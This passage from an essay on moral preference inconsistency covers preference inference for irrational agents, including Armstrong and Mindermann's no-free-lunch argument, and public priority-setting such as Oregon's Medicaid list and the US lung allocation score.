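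The list also includes measures that nobody had put into effect. If an agency rejects a rule that would cost \$1 billion for each year of life, the high price is no evidence of inconsistency. The legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made this point in *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998) about an earlier, much-quoted table of costs. Her point doesn't undermine the estimate by Tengs and Graham in the same way, because they took into account how far the country had carried out each measure.

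A deeper difficulty is that no single body made all these decisions. Hospitals and insurers decide on most medical treatments, while separate agencies regulate roads, workplaces and pollution under different laws. The Environmental Protection Agency is not allowed to consider cost when it sets national standards for air quality. The money also comes from different people, and a factory owner who doesn't have to install a filter won't spend the savings on someone else's heart surgery. So the spread may show that the country saves fewer lives than it could, without showing that any one agency contradicts itself. It would count against the country having a single moral utility function only if the country were a group agent in Pettit's sense, but nobody had made these agencies keep their decisions consistent with one another.

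Costs also varied enormously among measures against similar risks, such as toxins, which are fairer to compare. Consent and dread are less likely to explain this variation, since people rarely choose to be exposed to any toxin, but errors in the estimates probably explain part of it. A clear inconsistency would require one body that made both decisions and knew the costs. Suppose a health ministry pays \$100,000 per year of life to screen patients for kidney disease in one city, but refuses to pay \$10,000 per year of life to screen similar patients in another. If the ministry can't identify a difference between the two groups that it considers morally relevant, then no utility function that counts every patient's years as good could make both decisions the best use of its money.

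## Whether behaviour can reveal the preferences of an irrational agent

On an optimistic view, an inconsistent agent has true preferences, and its behaviour results from those preferences and some errors. A ministry that pays ten times as much to save a year of life in one city as in another may still have a settled view of what a year of life is worth, but perhaps somebody miscounted or a minister panicked before an election. Similarly, people who reverse their rankings when the question changes may have a firm ranking that some questions distort. If an observer could remove the effect of the errors, a utility function might represent the true preferences.

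To infer an irrational agent's preferences from its behaviour, an observer has to know which parts of the behaviour are errors. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer can't work this out from behaviour alone, even after seeing all of it. They were writing about inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what people want by watching what they do, but their argument applies to any observer.

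### Three explanations of one official

Suppose an official must decide which of two patients gets a kidney. She gives it to the one who would gain more years of life, but she counts a newspaper story about a patient as five extra years. Ann would gain 12 years and has not been in the news. Ben would gain 9 years, but a newspaper has run a story about him, so the official counts his gain as 14 years and chooses him.

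Armstrong and Mindermann split any explanation of her behaviour into two parts. The reward function $R$ describes what she wants. The planner $p$ is the procedure, possibly biased, by which she turns her reward function into behaviour. Let $\pi$ be her policy, a complete list of what she would do in every situation. An explanation fits if $p(R) = \pi$. At least three do:

| Explanation | Reward if Ann gets the kidney | Reward if Ben gets it | How the official decides |
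|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | 12 | 9 | adds 5 for patients in the news, then picks the highest total |
| Publicity | 12 | 14 | picks the highest reward |
| Reversal | −12 | −14 | picks the lowest reward |

According to Mistake, she cares only about years of life, but the photograph makes Ben's claim look stronger to her than it is. According to Publicity, she thinks well-known patients should have some priority, and she acts on that view perfectly. According to Reversal, she wants patients to do badly and always does the opposite of what she wants. All three explanations predict the same choice between Ann and Ben, and between every other pair of patients, so watching her make more decisions won't show which one is correct.

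The choice between these explanations matters to someone who wants to act on the official's behalf, but not to someone who only wants to predict what she will do. If Mistake is right, Ann should get the kidney, and colleagues might serve the official better by hiding the newspaper. If Publicity is right, Ben should get it. If Reversal is right, throwing the kidney away would be best, since a reward of 0 is better than −12.

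In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong contrasts this with physics. He imagines a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts. The theory is silly, but an engineer could safely use it because all its predictions would be right. A helper who accepted the wrong explanation of the official could also predict her perfectly, but still do the opposite of what she wants.

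### The no-free-lunch theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann first show that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into $\pi$. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi$. So the official's decisions are compatible with her wanting nothing except to plant trees, provided that she is bad enough at pursuing that goal. Unlike the trivial utility function, the reward function here needn't be tailored to the behaviour, because the planner can be tailored instead.

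They call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after earlier results that no search method outperforms the others without assumptions about the problem. They also connect it with David Hume's point that we can't derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

A helper can't avoid the problem by hedging. Suppose rewards range from −1 to 1, and a helper who knows nothing about the official's reward function has to choose between Ann and Ben. If he chooses Ann, the official's reward may be −1 for Ann and 1 for Ben, so he loses 2 compared with the better choice, the most he could lose. A coin toss reduces the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues that whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which his expected loss is at least half the maximum.

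Researchers had long known about a milder ambiguity that remains even if the observer knows the planner. Suppose we add 5 points to an agent's score whenever it enters a certain situation and subtract them when it leaves. If we ignore discounting, the points cancel out, so the agent has no reason to behave differently. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) proves that behaviour reveals a reward function only up to adjustments of this kind, even when the observer knows how the environment works and how the agent randomises between actions.

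This milder ambiguity matters little. According to *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), an observer with the right model of such an agent will infer a reward function that ranks all policies in the same order as the true one. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes a 2021 result that observing the agent in two sufficiently different environments determines its rewards up to a constant. But sending the official to a second hospital wouldn't help us decide between Mistake and Publicity, because both predict the same behaviour there.

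### Why simplicity doesn't settle the question

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. That seems to count against Reversal, which looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the explanation, a measure known as Kolmogorov complexity. By this measure, Reversal is hardly more complicated than Publicity. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with each reward function what $p$ would do with its opposite. Then

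$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi.$$

So if an explanation fits, it will still fit when we reverse both of its parts. Reversing them adds only a few characters to the program. We therefore can't use simplicity to distinguish what the official wants from the exact opposite, and this is true of Mistake as well as Publicity.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three explanations that they call degenerate because they give no useful account of what anyone wants:

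- The official wants nothing, and her planner is just the list of what she does.
- She gets a reward of 1 whenever she does what the list says and 0 otherwise, and she always picks the highest reward.
- She gets −1 whenever she does what the list says and 0 otherwise, and she always picks the lowest reward.

These are about as simple as an explanation can be. Let $K$ stand for the length of the shortest program. From any explanation that fits, we can get the policy with one short extra instruction, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. And from the policy we can get a degenerate explanation with another short instruction, such as "give a reward of 1 for doing what $\pi$ says". If neither instruction is longer than $c$, then

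$$K(\text{degenerate explanation}) \ \le\ K(\pi) + c \ \le\ K(p,R) + 2c.$$

So no explanation that fits the official's behaviour can be much simpler than the degenerate ones, in which she wants nothing or never makes mistakes. An observer who looks only for the shortest explanation may settle on one of these.

It is less certain that the right explanation is much more complex than these. In the small example, Mistake and Publicity both add 5 for patients in the news, and they differ only in whether this is part of the planner or the reward function. We therefore can't use simplicity to choose between them, but the wrong one isn't clearly simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann think the difference in complexity is large for real people because a reasonable explanation has to specify how far each act departs from what the person wants. In one experiment, people's social security numbers affected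 how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would need to include the size of this bias for every product and every person.

Armstrong and Mindermann add that judgements about what counts as an error vary between cultures, between people, and within one person. When Slovic and Tversky argued with participants in 1974 about which answer to a puzzle was rational, some of the participants changed their minds. If a judgement depends on who makes it and when, it contains information that the behaviour doesn't. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this part of their argument as a conjecture. Some of their evidence is that nobody has yet found a simple procedure for inferring people's values from their behaviour.

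Armstrong and Mindermann accept that the length of a program depends on the programming language, that one could invent a language in which a single character stands for Mistake, and that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a reasonable language. But the steps in their argument, such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number in a list, are short in any ordinary language. And anyone designing a language to favour the right explanation would already have to know which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann also found that penalising programs that take a long time to run does not solve the problem.

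### Assuming which departures are errors

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, the observer therefore needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as nearly rational, and these don't come from the observations alone. We make such assumptions all the time, since nobody would seriously use Reversal to explain a colleague's behaviour. But it isn't always obvious which to make. A comment on Armstrong's post describes someone who drinks coffee every morning but would prefer not to need it. If we call her coffee drinking a mistake, we could say the same of avoiding heroin, since people who avoid it would be happy and want more if they tried it. Most people accept the first claim and reject the second, although both can fit all the observed behaviour.

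*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) presents an early method that makes its assumptions explicit. It allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to whatever is immediate. In a simple version, an agent divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + d$. It prefers \$100 now, which it values at 100, to \$110 tomorrow, which it values at 55. But it prefers \$110 in 31 days, valued at about 3.4, to \$100 in 30 days, valued at about 3.2. On the thirtieth day, it changes its mind and takes the \$100.

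In their main example, Alice walks towards a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Suppose the doughnut is worth 6 to her, the shop is three steps from where she started and the café is five. If $C$ is the value of the café, her setting off towards it means that

$$\frac{C}{1+5} > \frac{6}{1+3}, \quad\text{so } C > 9.$$

At the door of the shop, the doughnut is zero steps away and the café is two. Her going in means that

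$$6 > \frac{C}{1+2}, \quad\text{so } C < 18.$$

So the café is worth between 9 and 18 to her, even though she ate the doughnut. An observer who assumed that she was rational would struggle to explain her route. If she had been rational and walked to the café, we would have learned only that it was worth more than 6. A bias can make behaviour more informative if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) studied this possibility in simulations, and later researchers cite it for finding that some irrational people reveal more about their rewards than perfectly rational ones.

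Evans and colleagues wrote a program that estimates an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Given an agent who chose doughnuts on two of three occasions, the program estimated a probability of 0.59 that the agent preferred the café. Of 50 people who saw the same choices, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points.

Agreement with human judges can't show that the program found the agent's true preferences, even though they are a natural standard. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to people too, so when people agree about what somebody wants, they must be relying on shared assumptions. The program makes inferences like ours because Evans and colleagues gave it assumptions like ours. Assumptions about doughnuts and temptation are fairly uncontroversial. Agreed assumptions are much harder to find for the kidney official, because some people think public sympathy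 biases medical decisions and others think officials should respect it.

### When the model of the errors is slightly wrong

No model of human error will be perfect, so it matters how large an error a small mistake in the model can cause. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that when people choose from a continuous range of actions, a model can be as close as we like to their true behaviour in every situation and still lead to a very large error in the inferred reward. However, the proof relies on a constructed case in which the person behaves oddly at exactly the actions the observer happened to see.

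They thought this was unlikely in practice. They proved that, under a condition called strong log-concavity, the expected error in the reward is at most proportional to the average error in the model, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on the expected error. Informally, the condition means that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never makes her switch to vanilla. The condition held for many of the biases they simulated but failed in a simple navigation problem.

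Skalse and Abate are more pessimistic. They object that Hong and colleagues assumed there was a single best-fitting reward function and measured errors by how far the inferred numbers were from the true ones. Suppose Ann and Ben have true rewards of 0.01 and −0.01, and the observer infers −0.01 and 0.01. The inferred numbers are close to the true ones, but they reverse the ranking. If he had inferred 100 and −100, the numbers would be far off but the ranking would be right. Skalse and Abate used a measure that treats two reward functions as identical when they rank all policies the same way. They concluded that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

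Skalse and Abate's measure is better for moral preferences, because what matters is whether the observer would make the choices the official thinks right. Their result means a nearly correct account of her biases doesn't guarantee a nearly correct account of her values.

More recent work allows for other kinds of error. *More Than Irrational* (2025) attributes irrational behaviour to imperfect memory. It assumes that both the person and the observer know how the environment works, and says that its model of memory is probably too simple for realistic agents. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still learning how to get what they want. It proves that an observer can infer such a person's rewards in some settings, but that no method can guarantee this in others. All these methods still start from an assumption about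 which errors people make.

### Armstrong's plan for building a utility function

Looking at how a person decides can provide more evidence of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who stays in the game against a very confident opponent. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have inferred from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but an observer who could read her decision procedure might be able to tell which motive she had. The observer would still need to know which parts of the procedure represented the cards and which represented the opponent.

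Armstrong later based a research programme on this kind of evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) discusses the programme, which starts with what he calls partial preferences. These are comparisons that a person makes in her own mental picture of the world between situations that differ in one respect, such as whether a patient lives ten years longer. Armstrong treats these comparisons as her preferences by definition. That is a normative assumption too, but it rests on what happens inside her head, so the theorem about behaviour doesn't rule it out.

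He would find the comparisons by asking short hypothetical questions that disturb her thinking as little as possible. He would then weight each comparison by its strength, extend it to situations she hasn't considered, and add the results. People also have preferences about their preferences, and these can raise or lower the weights. Suppose the official gives a weight of 5 to years of life and 2 to helping patients she has read about, but wishes that newspapers didn't influence her. Her wish might reduce the 2 to 0.5. The resulting function would be somewhere between Mistake and Publicity.

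Armstrong acknowledges that this procedure constructs a utility function rather than discovers one. Other reasonable ways of weighting and combining the comparisons would give other functions, and he hopes that all of them would at least avoid disasters. In *Full toy model for preference learning*, he tried the procedure on an invented agent with contradictory and incomplete preferences, and began to suspect that there was a cleaner way to combine them.

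The plan has two weaknesses as an account of moral preferences. It separates what a person thinks is right from what she merely wants only if she makes that distinction herself, so a selfish person gets a selfish utility function. It also relies on her answers to questions, which tend to be least stable for the hard trade-offs that the weights are supposed to measure.

### Oesterheld's weighted candidates

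Instead of building one function, an observer could keep many candidates and weight them. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, uses Bayes' theorem for this. Let $s$ be a physical object, such as the official, at a certain time, and let $u$ be a candidate utility function. Its weight is

$$P(u \mid s) = \frac{P(s \mid u)\,P(u)}{P(s)}.$$

Here $P(u)$ is higher for simpler functions. $P(s \mid u)$ is the probability that a roughly rational designer who wanted to maximise $u$ would have chosen to make $s$. This probability is low if many other objects would have served $u$ just as well. For a stone, most of the weight goes to functions that value all outcomes equally.

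Suppose the official has only two candidate utility functions. One counts only years of life and has a prior probability of 0.8, and the other also counts publicity and has a prior probability of 0.2. A designer would have produced someone like her with probability 0.1 under the first function and 0.6 under the second. Multiplying each prior by the matching probability gives 0.08 and 0.12, and dividing each by their sum gives weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Oesterheld then measures how good a course of events is for her by the weighted sum of the two utilities.

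This method gives Reversal almost no weight, since nobody who wanted patients to do badly would design an official who saves them. But it excludes Reversal only by assuming approximate rationality, and the same assumption favours Publicity over Mistake, because it makes any regular bias look like a preference. If we changed $P(s \mid u)$ to allow for the influence of newspapers, Mistake might get most of the weight, but we can't tell from the official's decisions whether to make that change.

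Oesterheld thinks there is only the physical object, with no utility function behind it, so the weighted sum is as real as her preferences get. He doesn't claim that the weights measure our uncertainty about a hidden fact. He also acknowledges that nobody could compute the formula, and that it requires a definition of rational choice that philosophers haven't agreed on. When he adds up the utilities of different individuals, he faces the same problem with units as Harsanyi.

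### The same dispute in economics

Economists traditionally judged whether a policy makes people better off by asking what people would choose. When they found that choices depend on irrelevant details, some economists tried to work out what people would have chosen without their mistakes. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a method that avoids guessing at true preferences. They separate the options from the frame, which is any feature of the situation that might affect a choice without making an option better or worse. They count one option as unambiguously better than another if the person never chooses the second when both are available, whatever the frame.

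Suppose we ask the official to choose between Ann and Ben, with and without Ben's photograph. She chooses Ben when she sees it and Ann when she doesn't, so neither choice is unambiguously better. But she chooses Carol, who would gain 20 years, over Ben with or without the photograph, so we can still rank Carol above Ben.

The surviving rankings never form a cycle. A cycle would require that the official never chose L when W was available, never chose S when L was available, and never chose W when S was available. She then couldn't choose any policy if we offered her all three. Since she has to choose something, a cycle is impossible. However, the surviving rankings can leave many pairs of options unranked. For example, if a student in Lemli and Landy's study reversed their preference between two cancer treatments, the method would leave those treatments unranked for that student.

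Bernheim and Rangel's method needs a normative assumption too, because somebody has to decide what counts as a frame. If being in the news is a morally relevant fact about Ben, then Ben with a photograph and Ben without one are different options, and the official's choices don't conflict. The method also can't detect a bias that is always present. If the official reads the newspaper every morning and nobody ever sees her decide without it, her preference for famous patients will look consistent. Bernheim and Rangel would let the observer discard choices that a person made while misunderstanding the options. That helps if the photograph makes her think Ben is sicker than he is, but not if she knows the facts and the photograph only makes her feel more for him.

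Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject the idea that mistakes conceal true preferences. They argue that economists who try to correct people's mistakes are imagining a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell. They see no evidence in psychology for such an agent. A person could reason faultlessly and still want different things in different contexts, because correct reasoning doesn't require her feelings to stay the same. If they are right, Mistake can explain the official only if she has a context-free ranking for the photograph to distort.

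This objection is more radical than Armstrong and Mindermann's. They show only that behaviour can't reveal a true reward function, whether or not one exists. The experiments on moral judgement give each side some support, because people's answers were stable for easy comparisons but not for hard ones. Bernheim and Rangel's method sensibly tends to keep the easy comparisons and drop the hard ones, but a utility function must also rank the options in the hard ones.

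### Inferring the preferences of a group

An observer could try to build a parliament's utility function from those of its members. In *combining individual preference utility functions*, Armstrong considers weighting each person's function by the intensity of their preferences and adding the weighted functions, as in Harsanyi's theorem. He points out that many people have preferences about how others should live, such as which religion they should follow, and that this counts against simply adding everything together.

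Alternatively, the observer could treat the parliament as a single agent and infer its preferences from what it does. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose a test for when this is legitimate. They count something as an agent if it responds to every situation in the way that is best by some utility function. A group is a collective agent if a simpler model, with one decision-maker in place of the members, correctly predicts the group's behaviour, including what happens when somebody intervenes. Suppose a campaign changes the members' preferences. If we translate the campaign into a change in the group's utility function, we should predict the same result as we would from the members themselves.

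Jørgensen and colleagues tried this in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and citizens' preferences depended on their own country's pollution and the world total. The researchers changed the citizens' tastes for pollution, as a tax might, and measured how well a model with only five agents predicted the new pollution levels. They compared the model's predictions with a baseline of no change in pollution.

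| How each country votes | Error with five agents | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median citizen's choice wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

So whether a country behaves like a single agent can depend heavily on its voting rule. This test is easier to pass than Pettit's, because it doesn't require the country to have reasons or to stand by its past judgements. The simulation also favoured the median rule, because each country only had to choose a number, and citizens who like some pollution but dislike too much of it have single-peaked preferences. A parliament whose majority preferences cycle among three kidney policies would be harder to model as one agent.

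The problem of inferring preferences returns at the level of the group. Jørgensen and colleagues note that anything counts as an agent if it may have a constant utility function, since every response is then as good as any other. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its way of deciding changes with the circumstances. But a non-trivial agent's preferences can still be ambiguous. In their model, country $c$ chooses the pollution level

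$$q_c = \frac{A_c}{2B_c} - \frac{D_c}{B_c}\,Q,$$

where $Q$ is the world total, $A_c$ reflects how much the country likes its own pollution, $B_c$ how quickly it has had enough, and $D_c$ how much it dislikes the total. If $Q$ is 10 and the country chooses 3, the first term could be 5 and $D_c/B_c$ could be 0.2. Or they could be 8 and 0.5, in which case the country likes pollution more and also worries more about the world. To tell these apart, Jørgensen and colleagues changed the tastes of citizens in the other countries and observed how $q_c$ responded to the new total.

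We can infer a country's utility function from its behaviour if we assume that the country chooses what is best by that function. Without this assumption, a country with the opposite utility function that always chose the worst level would fit the behaviour equally well. Interventions can't distinguish the two, because both countries would respond to every intervention in the same way.

Suppose a parliament keeps passing laws that favour patients in the news. Its members may believe that public sympathy should count, which corresponds to Publicity. Or they may care only about years of life, but their timetable gives an early vote to any bill in the headlines, and other bills run out of time. This corresponds to Mistake. A parliament is in some ways easier to study than a person, because it publishes its rules and its members explain their votes in public. If it changed its timetable and the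 favouritism disappeared, an observer would know that the timetable had caused it. But he would still need a standard for calling the favouritism an error, and the most natural place to look for one is in the principles that the parliament has adopted.

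## Writing moral priorities down: the argument and two public cases

A parliament's principles can help us identify its errors only if it has said what they are. It could do so with an explicit moral preference system, which is a written ranking, set of weights or rule of combination that fixes in advance how it will trade off moral considerations. Inconsistency seems to give every public body a reason to have one:

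1. People and public bodies rank moral options inconsistently.
2. Anyone who decides on their behalf needs a definite standard.
3. If nobody has written a standard down, the decision will depend on how someone words the question or orders the votes.
4. Therefore public bodies should write their standards down.

The first premise is true mainly of hard choices. People gave stable answers about who should get a kidney when nearly everyone agreed, and majority cycles are rare in large electorates. A ministry might need a written rule to weigh years of life against urgency, though nobody needs one to prefer saving ten patients to saving nine.

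The second premise depends on how many decisions there are. A ministry can choose a site for one hospital without a general standard. But if hundreds of officials judge thousands of similar patients, two people with the same claim may be treated differently because different officials judged them. Even then, the standard needn't rank everything. The kidney official couldn't rank L (most years of life gained) against S (sickest first), but she could say that W (longest wait first) was better than a coin toss between L and S.

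The third premise is too strong, since custom and professional training can keep decisions fairly steady without a written rule. But it is sometimes true, as it was in Oregon in the 1980s. The state was cutting people from Medicaid, the American public insurance programme for people on low incomes, while John Kitzhaber was both an emergency doctor and a state legislator. According to Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026), he met a patient who had lost his coverage through those cuts, stopped taking expensive blood pressure medicine and had a massive stroke. The patient lost his medicine because of how the legislature had balanced its budget. As far as we know, no legislator had judged that preventing strokes mattered less than the treatments Oregon still paid for.

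Writing a standard down also doesn't remove the influence of wording, because somebody has to ask people what the weights should be. Judging by Lemli and Landy's experiments, a ministry that set its weights by matching would probably value survival more than one that asked people to choose. Either ministry would at least apply the same weights to every patient, which is fairer than letting each patient's treatment depend on how an official worded the question.

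### Consistency, gaps and reflective equilibrium

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would need a fourth, that a consistent standard is better than inconsistent decisions. But a consistent standard can be a bad one, such as a rule that gives every kidney to the tallest patient. The official ranked W above L, L above S, and S above W. She could have made her ranking consistent by giving up any one of these judgements, which would have left her with W-L-S, L-S-W or S-W-L. She can't use consistency to choose between them. Writing one down would settle what she does, but she wouldn't have discovered which policy is right.

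Some gaps in a ranking may also be worth keeping. If the official sees no common measure for years of life and urgency, a precise exchange rate would misrepresent what she thinks. She could write a rule that covers only the cases she can rank, and draw lots for the rest or refer them to a panel.

In *Tragic Choices* (1978), Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave a more political reason for leaving priorities unwritten. They argued that societies often disguise how they ration life-saving goods because rationing openly would damage the belief that life is beyond price. I don't think this justifies hiding the rationing from patients, since someone refused treatment has an obvious interest in knowing why. But Calabresi and Bobbitt were right that people react badly to open rationing. Oregon's attempt to rank treatments so that it could insure more people caused a national controversy, while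 other states removed thousands of families from Medicaid with little protest.

If a written standard is only one choice among several, the people who write it need a way to revise it. The philosopher John Rawls described one in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it reflective equilibrium. A person starts with judgements she has made calmly and without a personal stake about particular cases, then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she gives up whichever she is less sure of, and continues until her principles and judgements fit together.

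Suppose the official writes down that years of life gained should decide who gets a kidney. She notices that patients over 75 would then almost never get one. She could add some weight for urgency, or decide that the rule is right and her discomfort was only habit. Writing the rule down lets her work out what it implies for patients she hadn't thought about.

Reflective equilibrium explains how to correct a moral standard better than it explains how to prove one right. The philosopher Richard Brandt objected that someone can make her prejudices fit together without making them any more credible. People who start in different places may also end with different principles. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study, the order in which philosophers read moral cases affected which principles they later accepted, so even one person might reach different equilibria on different days.

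### Oregon's first list

In 1989 Oregon set up a commission to rank medical treatments for Medicaid. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund, but it couldn't change the order. The commission's members were five physicians, four citizens, a public health nurse and a social services worker (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

The commission published a draft in 1990 that ranked well over a thousand pairs of conditions and treatments by cost-effectiveness. For each pair it calculated

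$$\frac{\text{cost of treatment}}{\text{gain in quality of life} \times \text{years the gain lasts}},$$

and put the pairs with the lowest results first. It measured quality of life on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health, using ratings that Oregonians had given in a telephone survey. David Hadorn, a physician and health policy researcher, printed some of the results in *Setting Health Care Priorities in Oregon* (1991):

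| Treatment | Cost | Gain | Years | Cost per unit of benefit | Place on list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capping a tooth | \$38 | 0.08 | 4 | \$117.60 | 371 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | \$4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | \$117.80 | 372 |
| Splints for a painful jaw joint | \$99 | 0.16 | 5 | \$122.20 | 376 |
| Removing an inflamed appendix | \$5,744 | 0.97 | 48 | \$122.50 | 377 |

The fifth column comes from the commission's unrounded figures. Appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, in which the embryo grows outside the womb, can both be fatal. Members of the public and the commission itself thought it absurd to rank surgery for either below a minor treatment, and the commission withdrew the draft.

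Hadorn blamed cost-effectiveness analysis itself. He argued that it conflicts with what he called the Rule of Rescue, the powerful human urge to save a person whose life is in danger, and that the conflict can't be resolved. If he was right, better figures would still have led to absurd results, though different ones.

The physician David Eddy defended the method later that year in *Oregon's Methods: Did Cost-effectiveness Analysis Fail?* One surgery for ectopic pregnancy cost as much as about 105 tooth caps. By the commission's figures, those caps would produce a total benefit of

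$$105 \times 0.08 \times 4 \approx 34,$$

and the surgery would produce $0.71 \times 48 \approx 34$. So the draft implied that 105 caps were as good as one life-saving operation. Critics who imagined one cap against one life were making a different comparison. Eddy also thought that Oregon's data were too crude for a fair test of the method.

Later evidence supports Eddy's complaint about the data. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues (1996), in *Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness*, compared Oregon's lists with published economic studies. The correlation between the 1990 draft's ranking and the ranking based on those studies was −0.08, about what a random order would give. The two rankings should have been strongly correlated if the draft had followed cost-effectiveness as other researchers measured it.

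Better data would not have resolved Hadorn's objection, though. Many people who understood Eddy's arithmetic would still refuse to let a woman die so that 105 teeth could be treated. They would be rejecting the assumption that enough small benefits can add up to a life, much as people who consider Temkin's spectrum cases deny that any amount of itching could be as bad as torture. In Rawls's terms, the commission had found a conflict between a principle and its own judgements about cases, and it was more confident in the judgements.

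### How Oregon rebuilt the list

For its second attempt, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories, which its members ranked by judgement, drawing on values people expressed at community meetings. They ranked treatments that save someone from an acute, fatal condition and lead to full recovery first, and those that do little or nothing for quality of life last. The commission then ordered the treatments within each category by how much they helped, and moved individual items by hand when their position looked wrong.

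The list it published in 1991 had 709 items. The Los Angeles Times reported that treatment of bacterial pneumonia was first and treatment of babies born without brains was last. Hadorn found this list more sensible than the draft but thought its entries were too broad, because one line might cover both patients who would benefit greatly from a treatment and others who would hardly benefit. He recommended defining when each treatment was necessary.

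The new list matched published cost-effectiveness estimates more closely, even though the commission had mostly stopped using costs. Tengs and colleagues found a correlation of 0.39 for the 1991 list and about 0.25 for the lists of the next two years. Perhaps treatments that save a life and restore full health are often good value, so commissioners who cared about rescue produced a ranking closer to cost-effectiveness than their formula had.

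The changes made by hand are harder to assess. The Office of Technology Assessment, a research agency of the US Congress, found that these changes moved more than half of the items by at least 25 places. Some of the moves presumably corrected bad data. But the commission had published a ranking without a rule for producing it, so nobody could use the list to work out where a new treatment belonged. If two commissioners had moved similar treatments in opposite directions for different reasons, readers could not have detected the inconsistency from the published order.

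Critics also objected to whose care the list governed. Al Gore, then a senator, complained that Oregon was rationing health care only for its poorest women and children. Defenders replied that the state was insuring more people. Both were right. An explicit ranking can't settle this dispute, because the dispute is about how much money to put into the programme and whose care to ration, and the commission had no power over either.

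In August 1992 the federal government refused to approve Oregon's plan, saying it conflicted with the Americans with Disabilities Act. The ranking relied partly on the public's ratings of quality of life, and people without a disability may underrate life with one. Oregon removed those ratings and got approval the following year. The objection persisted, and in 2024 a legislative committee backed a bill to ban the ranking from using quality-adjusted life years, a measure that multiplies years of life by their quality. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, a letter thanking the committee, included the 1992 federal refusal.

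Oregon had published its method, so the objectors could identify the assumption they disliked. If a hundred doctors had quietly given less care to disabled patients, the same bias would have been much harder to prove.

Oregon changed its priorities again in 2008. The Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) describes nine ranked categories that emphasize prevention and managing chronic disease more than before, to keep people healthy instead of waiting until they need expensive care. Managing chronic disease has a weight of 75, while treating a fatal condition to cure it has a weight of 40. The commission multiplies these weights by a score for the treatment's effects, so a cure for a fatal condition needs a score nearly twice as high to rank equally with managing a chronic disease.

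This is close to the reverse of the 1991 list, in which rescue came first. Either the commission had learned something about what keeps people alive, or its members' values had changed. The stated reasons suggest at least some learning, since preventing strokes can save more people than treating them. But Oregon's written system has clearly produced a series of different sets of moral preferences rather than one stable set, along with a public record of when each replaced the last.

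The 2026 list ranks pregnancy first and the birth of an infant second. An eye inflammation at number 471 falls just below the funding cutoff. Kitzhaber, who later became governor, still defends the list as a transparent and accountable way to decide what the state covers. Federal officials want Oregon to move away from parts of it by January 2027, and a bill to remove the list from state law failed in February. According to Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan “Is Dead,” Sponsor Says* (2026), the state's health agency said it would make the required changes administratively and try to preserve the spirit of the list.

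### The lung allocation score

Oregon's commissioners ranked kinds of treatment. Since March 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the American transplant system, has used a formula to rank individual people who need a lung.

Under the old rules, OPTN sorted candidates into 36 classes by features such as age, blood type and distance from the donor, and ranked them only within each class. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs*, Miller and Alcorn (2021) criticize these rules for placing a candidate with the donor's exact blood type 249 nautical miles away ahead of a candidate with a compatible blood type 251 nautical miles away, however much sicker the second candidate was.

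The new score has a maximum of 100 points. For each attribute $i$, OPTN gives the candidate a rating $R_i$ from 0 to 1 and multiplies it by a weight $W_i$:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i W_iR_i.$$

In 2023 the weights were:

- 25 for urgency, which depends on how long the candidate would live without a transplant over the next year.
- 25 for expected survival in the five years after a transplant.
- 15 for being hard to match, divided equally between blood type, height and immune sensitivity.
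- 20 for being under 18.
- 5 for having donated an organ while alive.
- 10 for placement efficiency, which favours candidates near the donor.

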